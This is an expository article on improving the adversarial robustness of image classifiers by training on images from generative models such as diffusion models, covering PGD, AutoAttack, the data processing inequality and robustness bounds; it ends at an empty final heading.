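# Training more reliable classifiers with data distributions learned by generative models

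## What does it mean to train on a learned data distribution?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck" for a photograph. Engineers build one by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until it labels a training set correctly. But the training set is a finite sample from a distribution, and in use the classifier's performance on the rest of that distribution is what matters. Someone may also have tampered with the inputs. A change too slight for a person to notice can flip the label that an otherwise accurate network gives an image. Researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example.

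More training data makes networks harder to fool, but real examples are slow and expensive to collect and label. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) asked whether the extra examples could come from a proxy distribution, which is any distribution that approximates the real one and can be sampled in its place. The usual proxy is the output of a generative model, which is fitted to a set of examples so that it produces new ones like them. Training on a learned data distribution means fitting such a model to the training set, sampling new examples from it, and training the classifier on both the new and the real examples. The new examples are called generated data, or synthetic data in some papers. Almost all the evidence comes from image classification.

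### From average loss to worst-case loss

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of such pairs and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.) Supervised training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss:

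$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

We cannot compute this expectation because we don't know $\mathcal{D}$, so training minimises the average loss over the training set instead. This average is close to the expectation when the training set is large, but a network trained on few examples can fit them far better than it fits the distribution.

That objective doesn't include an attacker, so it can produce networks that fail under attack. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard, lists a normally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but 0.00% under attack.

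Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each example. The outer minimum is training, which finds parameters that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss on an example is small enough, no change in $S$ can make the network misclassify it, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet. Minimising this objective is called adversarial training.

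Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds the perturbation in small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, not the parameters. For every colour value in the image, the gradient's sign gives the direction in which a change would raise the loss, and the step moves the value in that direction by a fixed step size $\eta$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that is too far from the original to the nearest permitted one. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, the usual settings on CIFAR-10. Four steps in the same direction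 take a value to its limit, and the others matter where the gradient changes sign along the way.

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image, with the original label. Ten attack steps require ten forward and backward passes through the network before each update, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

PGD searches for the worst case but can miss it. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better. Their CIFAR-10 network has held up fairly well since. They reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for their method under a tougher test.

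Adversarial training has a weakness called robust overfitting. Late in training, robustness on test images starts to fall while the training loss continues to drop. According to Huang and colleagues, accuracy on unmodified images stays stable during this time, so someone watching only that accuracy would miss the problem.

### How large a change counts as small

A threat model specifies the kind of change an attacker may make, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets the maximum size of that change. The two common threat models measure size differently.

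An ℓ∞ budget limits how much the attacker can change each value in an image, but the attacker may change every value at once. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most code rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

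An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each of three color channels at 32 × 32 pixels. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by a little over two of its 256 levels, change a single value by half its range, or divide the change among the values in some other way.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes its leaderboard's budgets from earlier work, which had chosen values small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label.

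| Dataset | Training images | Classes | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | about 1.2 million | 1,000 | 4/255 | none |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet consists of full-size photographs. It is still difficult despite its smaller budget, because a classifier must distinguish between a thousand labels.

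Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to such changes is necessary but not sufficient. Rotating an image by a few degrees can exceed both budgets, though a person would still recognize what it shows. RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, which are visible changes that occur naturally. That test has no attacker and averages results over types and severities of corruption, whereas an adversarial test measures the worst case.

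### Three accuracies, and a standard attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers bound it from above and below.

The share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Papers normally report this upper bound as robust accuracy. For some classifiers, one can also prove that no change within the budget alters the answer on a given image. The share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds can be wide. Croce and colleagues note that certificates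 often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained for certification.

Weak attacks give loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they have made many defences look stronger than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of this problem to PGD itself, whose results depend heavily on the step size. Worse, if a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust when it isn't. For one CIFAR-10 model, dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate.

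Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. On RobustBench the attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

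RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard measure of robustness. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features tend to make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. Its most commonly reported task is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). Most results on generated data use the same setting.

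### Four ways to represent a distribution

A generative model turns random numbers into examples. Fitting it means choosing its parameters so that the examples it produces follow the same distribution as the training data. Four kinds of generative model matter here, and they differ in what they store and how they produce examples.

The class-conditional Gaussian is the crudest of these generative models. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) treats each CIFAR-10 image as a list of numbers and fits one multivariate Gaussian per class to its 5,000 training images. Each class is modeled by a mean image $\mu_y$ and a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of values varies together. A sample is $x = \mu_y + A_y n$, where $n$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $A_y$ is a matrix with $A_y A_y^\top$ equal to the covariance. The samples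 are varied but extremely blurry. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent separate clusters within a class, such as ships photographed from the side and ships photographed head-on.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a hidden code. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that each image $x$ arises from a short vector $z$, which follows a standard Gaussian, through a neural network called the decoder. The probability of an image is then an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute. So they train a second network, the encoder, to estimate which codes could have produced a given image, and they maximise a lower bound on the log-probability:

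$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps the encoder's codes close to the standard Gaussian. This lets us generate an image by drawing a code from the Gaussian and running the decoder once, because the code is likely to resemble those the decoder was trained on. OpenAI's *Generative models*, an early explainer, noted that VAE images tend to be slightly blurry.

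A generative adversarial network (GAN) never writes down a probability at all. A generator $g$ maps a random code $z$ to an image, and a second network, the discriminator $d$, outputs the probability that an image is real. Training pits them against each other:

$$\min_g \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log d(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - d(g(z)))\big]$$

GANs, which despite their name have no special connection with adversarial examples, produce a sample in one pass through the generator, so sampling takes little compute. During training, updates to the discriminator help it separate real from generated images, and updates to the generator make the two harder to separate. This game has its optimum exactly where the generated distribution equals the real one, a theorem that *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) attributes to Goodfellow and colleagues.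 But the conditions for reaching the optimum fail with real neural networks, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. In practice the two networks can oscillate, or the generator can collapse onto a narrow range of images. Such a collapse is a serious defect for a training set, since a million near-copies of one picture add very little.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a fixed process that mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $n$ over 1,000 steps:

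$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\; n$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so almost none of the image remains by the last step. A network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and learns to predict the noise $n$ by minimizing the squared error. This is ordinary regression, so training doesn't have to balance two competing networks, as it does in a GAN. Sampling starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, until an image emerges. The learned distribution is defined only implicitly, by the sequence of denoising steps. The original version needs 1,000 passes through the network to generate one image, compared with one pass for a GAN.

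Researchers usually score generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a fixed recognition network, fit a Gaussian to each set's features, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower score is better. The model that Ho and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Papers conventionally report the training-set score, although the test-set score better reflects what a classifier needs because it measures closeness to images outside the training set.

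### Fifty thousand images into a million

For example, a researcher can train a generative model on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and draw a million new images from it. The researcher then trains a classifier adversarially on both the real and the generated images.

The new images need labels. A class-conditional model generates an image of a requested class, so the label is already known. An unconditional model generates only the image, so an already trained classifier assigns a pseudo-label, the class it predicts. Gowal and colleagues used pseudo-labels for the images from their stronger generators. Their labelling classifier was a non-robust network that classified 95.68% of test images correctly, so a few of the labels will have been wrong.

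This procedure involves no new photographs. Earlier work had improved robustness with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Those images carried information that CIFAR-10 did not. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no outside source of information, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledged a widespread belief that samples from such generators are not diverse enough to train better classifiers.

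The first question about the method is why it should help at all, since the generator learns from the same images that the classifier already has. The second is how much it helps. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained with 300 million generated images, but this figure does not separate the effect of the data from that of larger networks and longer training. A third question is which generative models work best, and whether those that make the most convincing images also produce the most robust classifiers.

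## Why could samples from a model of the training set add anything?

A general result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what a generator fitted only to the training set can add. Suppose we compute $Z$ from $Y$, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with $X$. Then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the true distribution of photographs, $Y$ the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and $Z$ a million images from a generator trained on nothing else. The million images cannot carry more information about $X$ than the 50,000 did. Using both sets together doesn't get around this, because anyone who has the training set could fit the generator and draw the million images themselves.

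Yet classifiers trained on such images are more robust. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits the best possible use of the data, because adversarial training may fall far short of that limit. A generator's designers may also build assumptions about images into it, and the inequality doesn't cover those. In either case, generated data could help, especially if the classifier has too little data to begin with.

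### Robustness takes more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images, it got 87% right without an attack and 47% with one, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. Much of the network's resistance to attacks therefore did not carry over to new images.

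To find out whether a shortage of data could cause this, they studied a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma n$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed, unknown vector, and $n$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The learner averages $y_i x_i over its training examples to get $w$, an estimate of $\mu$. It then labels a new input $x$ with the sign of $w^\top x$.

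Let $d = 3072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every entry of $\mu$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma = d^{1/4} \approx 7.4$, the noise scale that Schmidt and colleagues use. Each entry of a sample then has a signal of size 1 and noise about seven times as large. A single entry is a poor predictor of the class, but all 3,072 together identify it almost perfectly.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$ moves every entry by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts. This lowers the score of the correct label by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s entries, written $\|w\|_1$. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the resulting error in closed form, which in terms of accuracy is

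$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top w - \varepsilon \|w\|_1}{\sigma \|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $w$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the clean accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the formula gives approximately these values:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
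| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 30 | above 99.9% | 92% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 99.7% |

With ten examples, the classifier's clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but its accuracy under attack is below the 50% it would get by always answering $+1$. This is because $w$ still contains noise, which mostly cancels out across entries on clean inputs but which an attacker can make add up. The signal adds about 1 per entry to the correct label's score, however many examples the learner has, and the attack subtracts half the average size of $w$'s entries. After one example that average is about 6, nearly all of it noise, so the attack subtracts 3, more than the signal adds. After a hundred examples the average is 1.06, so the attack subtracts only 0.53.

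Schmidt and colleagues proved that for large $d$ no learning algorithm can do much better than averaging. Averaging succeeds with about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and every algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half if it gets fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. For clean accuracy, one example can be enough at any $d$. In their proof, the attacker takes the best guess at $\mu$ that a learner could make from the examples, subtracts it from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples. With few examples the best guess is close to zero, so the change fits within the attacker's budget.

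But the bound is loose at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. For $d = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the exact version gives a lower bound on robust error of 29% after one example and almost zero after two. Real images also show a gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy needed.

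### Real photographs without labels

A generator can supply images much more readily than reliable labels, so it is more useful when a robust classifier is short of images than when it is short of labels. In the Gaussian problem, the learner is short of inputs. With ten labelled examples, it can label new inputs with 99.8% accuracy. Given ninety unlabelled inputs, it can label them itself and average all hundred examples, which makes it about as robust as if it had started with a hundred labelled examples.

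Carmon and colleagues tried the same thing on CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to select 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images that resembled the ten classes, and gave them pseudo-labels from a normally trained network. Then they trained a second network adversarially on the old and new images together. Its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best comparable network without extra images. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. These attacks predate AutoAttack, but Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, quote a similar rise, from 53.08% to 59.53%. The extra images didn't make the network robust without adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues used them in ordinary training, the network reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

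On SVHN, pseudo-labels improved robustness almost as much as true labels. Adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the gain from an equal number of labelled ones.

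The extra images didn't have to be very well chosen. Carmon and colleagues still got noticeable gains when half of them were random pictures from the larger collection. Returns diminished as the number of images grew, with 100,000 giving roughly half the benefit of 500,000.

### A fitted Gaussian has nothing to add

All of those were new photographs, so they could add information without violating the data processing inequality. The Gaussian problem shows how much generated examples differ from new photographs in this respect.

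Suppose the learner has ten examples, fits a Gaussian to each class, with means $w$ and $-w$, and draws a million new examples from these Gaussians. Averaging the new examples gives back $w$, plus a sampling error of about 0.007 per entry. But $w$ was wrong by about 2.4 per entry, and the generated examples have the same error. Robust accuracy stays at 47% however many examples the learner generates, while ninety real examples would have raised it to 99.7%.

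Resampling is useless here because the average of the examples already contains all their information about $\mu$. The Gaussian problem can therefore explain why robust classifiers are short of data, but not why generated images would reduce the shortage on CIFAR-10. If they do, the generator must be adding assumptions, the pseudo-labels must be helping, or ordinary adversarial training must be leaving information in the training set unused.

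### Assumptions built into the generator

Xing and colleagues worked out a case in which built-in assumptions are what makes the difference. The task is to predict a number $y = \theta_0^\top x + \text{noise}$ from inputs that follow a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Without an attacker, the best weights are $\theta_0$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. With an ℓ2 attacker, the best weights are

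$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \lambda \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

for some $\lambda > 0$ that depends on the budget. The matrix in front shrinks $\theta_0$ most along directions in which the inputs vary little, since a small attack can swamp the signal there. So a robust learner has to know how the inputs are distributed, as well as how $y$ depends on them. A clean learner needs only the second.

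Suppose we know that entries of $x$ far apart in the list are almost uncorrelated. We can then estimate $\Sigma$ much more accurately from the same examples by suppressing the entries of the covariance matrix that should be small. There is no obvious way to use this knowledge directly in adversarial training, but we can build a generator from the improved estimate and train on its samples. Xing and colleagues proved that, with unlimited generated samples, the error due to this generator becomes negligible compared with the error due to the labels, even though the generator has seen only the original examples.

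This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the assumption about distant entries did not come from the data. Schmidt and colleagues had similarly found that an assumption could replace data, without using a generator. In a second toy problem, where every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, a linear classifier again needs many examples to be robust. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1, so a single example is enough. When they added a rounding layer to networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, the networks needed significantly less data to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are not close to black and white.

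It is harder to say which assumption a diffusion model contributes. It is probably not that nearby pixels are related, because convolutional layers build that in and the classifiers have them too. Still, there is good evidence that the model contributes something. Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier on a million images from the diffusion model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel and no real ones. It was more robust than a classifier trained on the 50,000 real images from which the generator had learned. The generated set cannot contain more information about photographs than the real set, so adversarial training on the real set must have left some of that information unused.

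### Labels from a more accurate classifier

Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the network that labels the generated images classifies almost 96% of test images correctly, about ten percentage points more than a typical robust network. The gain may therefore come from what the labelling network has learned, with the generated images only serving to transfer it to the robust network.

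Xing and colleagues' theory splits the extra error of a robust model trained on pseudo-labelled samples into a part due to the labeller's mistakes, a part due to samples that don't follow the true distribution, and a term for the interaction between the two. In ordinary training, the labeller's mistakes cancel any benefit from the samples, because even with unlimited samples the second model would only reproduce the labeller, including its errors.

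The labeller's errors matter less under attack, roughly because the formula for $\theta_\varepsilon$ applies the same shrinking matrix to an error in the estimate of $\theta_0$ as to $\theta_0$ itself. In simulations, the error caused by wrong labels fell further below the error of plain adversarial training as the attack grew stronger. This would explain why researchers had seen generated data improve robustness a lot but clean accuracy very little. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression and assumes that the generator is independent of the real examples, although the covariance example doesn't need that assumption. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to regression with many input variables and to two-layer neural networks, which are still far simpler than the networks in the experiments.

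Gowal and colleagues tested how much the labeller matters by using less accurate classifiers to label the generated images. Their baseline network, trained ten times on CIFAR-10 alone, averaged 54.44% robust accuracy. With a million diffusion images labelled by their best classifier, the same kind of network reached 60.73%. With a labeller that got only 74.47% of test images right, it still reached 58.15%, which is more than half of the gain. Accurate labels clearly help, but they are probably not the main source of the improvement.

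### Less memorisation

The 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues found is a sign that adversarially trained networks memorise their training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed how much this harms robust accuracy late in training. The paper reported this robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Early stopping, which ends training before robust accuracy on held-out images begins to fall, matched the gains of virtually every recent improvement to adversarial training. No other standard remedy, including regularisation and data augmentation, did significantly better than early stopping when used alone.

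A million generated images are much harder to memorise than the CIFAR-10 training set. Gowal and colleagues trained their networks for about 19,000 updates on 1,024 images each, which is enough to show every CIFAR-10 training image about 400 times, or each of a million generated images about 20 times if the network trains only on those. Huang and colleagues describe training on diffusion images as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They also compared the internal features of networks trained with and without such images, and found that the generated images led to features that vary along fewer independent directions and generalise well, as we might expect of a network that has memorised less.

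Generated images do more than prevent the late decline, however. Early stopping keeps the best robust accuracy that a network reaches during training, while generated images raise that best value. Gowal and colleagues list Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network at 53.42% under AutoAttack, well below the 60.73% that a million diffusion images gave, though the two networks differ in other ways. Memorisation can still be part of the explanation, since a network may have memorised a good deal before its robust accuracy starts to fall.

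### Samples that complement the training set

Several methods make extra training images with much less computation than a generative model needs. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a patch, and AutoAugment applies a learned set of distortions. All three improve ordinary classifiers, but they have done little for adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues found that Cutout and AutoAugment brought essentially no improvement in robustness.

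Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that such images stay too close to the originals. They took 10,000 mixup images and used the feature space of a recognition network to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other mixup images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 90% of them and a test image for only 4%. They hypothesised that extra samples have to complement the training set by following the same distribution without duplicating its images. Samples from good generators come much closer to this, with nearest neighbours about as often in the test set as in the training set. The hypothesis describes which samples help, but how a generator can find them without new information still depends on its built-in assumptions.

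To test the hypothesis, the researchers used the class-conditional Gaussian, whose blurry samples don't duplicate any training image. They drew 100,000 samples for each CIFAR-10 class and trained the same kind of network on mixtures of real and generated images. With 80% real images in each batch, robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 55.37%.

This gain is small, and it is slightly overstated because 80% was the best of the proportions tried. The ten baseline runs had a spread of about 0.39 points, so a single run 0.93 points higher isn't overwhelming evidence. But every proportion of real images between 50% and 90% gave some improvement, which would be unlikely if the effect were only noise.

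If we accept the result, generated images don't have to look real to help. The generator doesn't need a sophisticated model of images either, because this one stores only the mean and covariance of each class, computed directly from the training set. A fitted Gaussian added nothing in the toy problem, where averaging already used all the information in the examples. On CIFAR-10 it added almost a point, which is further reason to think that adversarial training doesn't use all the information in its training set.

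Gowal and colleagues explain the gain by arguing theoretically that, for a classifier of unlimited capacity, a generator need only have some chance of producing every realistic image, provided that the labels are reliable. Xing and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between bias and variance. Samples from a poor generator bias the classifier towards the wrong distribution, but they also reduce variance by making its parameters depend less on the particular images in a small training set. The reduction in variance can outweigh the bias when few samples are added, but the bias outweighs it when many are. This is consistent with robust accuracy dropping below the baseline when less than 50% of the images were real.

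Xing and colleagues found the same trade-off using real photographs instead of generated ones. They trained a network to tell airplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled images and 4,000 pseudo-labelled images, half of which showed neither. Robust accuracy was 81.7% when the pseudo-labelled images had full weight and about 84% when their weight was reduced.

However, most of the gain depends on how closely the generator approximates real images. The diffusion model's images improved the same kind of network by 6.29 points, almost seven times as much as the Gaussian's blurry samples did.

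## When does robustness learned on generated data carry over to real data?

Adversarial training on a generator's images makes a classifier resist attacks on those images. In use, it will face attacks on real photographs, whose distribution is somewhat different. Sehwag and colleagues proved that, for suitable definitions of robustness and distance, the classifier's robustness on the two distributions differs by at most the distance between them. Gowal and colleagues looked for conditions under which using an imperfect generator does not reduce robustness.

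### Robustness as a distance

Sehwag and colleagues do not fix a perturbation budget. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, they measure how far it is to the nearest input that the classifier $h$ does not label $y$. If $h$ already gets $x$ wrong, this distance is zero. The average robustness of $h$ on a distribution is the expected distance:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

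Here $d$ can be any measure of distance, such as the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size of the change from $x$ to $x'$.

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the real distribution, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ for the generated one, and $S$ for a training set sampled from $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$. The robustness of $h$ on real data is then at least

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}} - \underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)\big|}_{\text{generalisation penalty}} - \underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big|}_{\text{distribution-shift penalty}}$$

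The generalisation penalty is the change in robustness between the training images and new images from the same generator. It normally shrinks as the training set grows, and a generator can supply millions of images. More samples do not reduce the distribution-shift penalty, which remains even if $h$ has fully learned the generator's distribution.

Training on photographs has no distribution-shift penalty, but with only 50,000 of them the generalisation penalty is large. Generated images help if they reduce the generalisation penalty by more than the distribution-shift penalty they add.

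### The bound and its proof

The distance in the theorem is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Within each class, pair real examples with generated ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, then average the result over the classes:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})\sim J}\,[d(x,\tilde{x})]\Big]$$

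Each $J$ is one way of pairing the examples of class $y$. Formally, it is a joint distribution whose two marginals are the real and the generated distribution of that class. If both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions, then for every classifier $h$

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$$

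The proof mainly uses the triangle inequality. Take a real image $x$ and its generated partner $\tilde{x}$, both of class $y$, and let $x'$ be the misclassified input nearest to $\tilde{x}$. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $d(x,\tilde{x}) + d(\tilde{x},x')$, so the nearest misclassified input to $x$ is no further away than that. Averaging over the best pairing gives $\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D}) \le \mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) + \mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$, and swapping the roles of real and generated data gives the other direction. The argument holds regardless of how $h$ was trained.

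Suppose each input is a single number, with real examples of the two classes at −1 and +1 and generated ones at −0.8 and +0.8. The classifier compares the input with a threshold $t$ between −0.8 and +0.8. A real positive example is $1-t$ from the threshold and a real negative one is $1+t$, so the average robustness is 1 for any such threshold. On generated data the average is 0.8. The best pairing of real and generated examples moves each one by 0.2, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the difference in average robustness.

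In this case the classifier is more robust on real data than on generated data. The bound limits only the size of this difference, not its direction. If the generated examples sat at −1.2 and +1.2 instead, the bound would still be 0.2, but the classifier would be less robust on real data than on generated data.

Sehwag and colleagues showed that such exact cases exist for any real distribution and any classifier. They move every example part of the way towards its nearest misclassified input, and the resulting distribution meets the bound with equality. This means no smaller multiple of the distance between the two distributions would work in general. They left open whether some training algorithm loses, on average, much less robustness than the bound allows.

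Much less robustness carries over in the Gaussian problem where resampling was useless. With ten real examples and unlimited generated ones, the classifier's average robustness by ℓ∞ distance is about 3.2 on generated data and 0.49 on real data. The real-data figure is just below the attacker's budget of 0.5, which is why robust accuracy was only 47%. The generalisation penalty has vanished, but the distribution-shift penalty removes nearly all the robustness. The theorem allows an even larger gap of about 9, which is the largest error in any single entry of the estimated mean.

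Sehwag and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They created a ten-class problem with one 128-dimensional Gaussian per class, trained a four-layer convolutional network to be robust on it, and altered the means and covariances to create a series of proxy distributions. The change in average robustness stayed below the bound for every proxy. They computed the bound with the Wasserstein-2 distance, a variant that has an exact formula for Gaussians but is never smaller than the distance in the theorem. Since the theorem is proven, the result mainly confirms that they measured the quantities properly, and it doesn't show how tight the bound is for photographs.

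### Mixing in real data

Most training runs mix real and generated images. If a fraction $p$ of the training distribution is real, the bound falls to $(1-p)$ times the distance, because only the generated part has to move.

Sehwag and colleagues note that $p$ is usually very small, so including the real data hardly changes the bound. With 50,000 photographs and ten million generated images, $p$ is about 0.5%. But the training loss can give real images more weight than their share of the data. A weight of 0.4 worked best in their experiments, and setting $p = 0.4$ in the formula cuts the bound by 40%.

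That reduction is probably an overestimate, because the theorem treats the real fraction as fresh draws from the real distribution, whereas training reuses the same 50,000 photographs repeatedly. Using them more heavily lowers the distribution-shift penalty but gives the network more opportunity to memorise them, which raises the generalisation penalty. Gowal and colleagues describe the same trade-off, saying that more real data makes the training images more realistic but less complementary to the training set.

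### What an average distance leaves out

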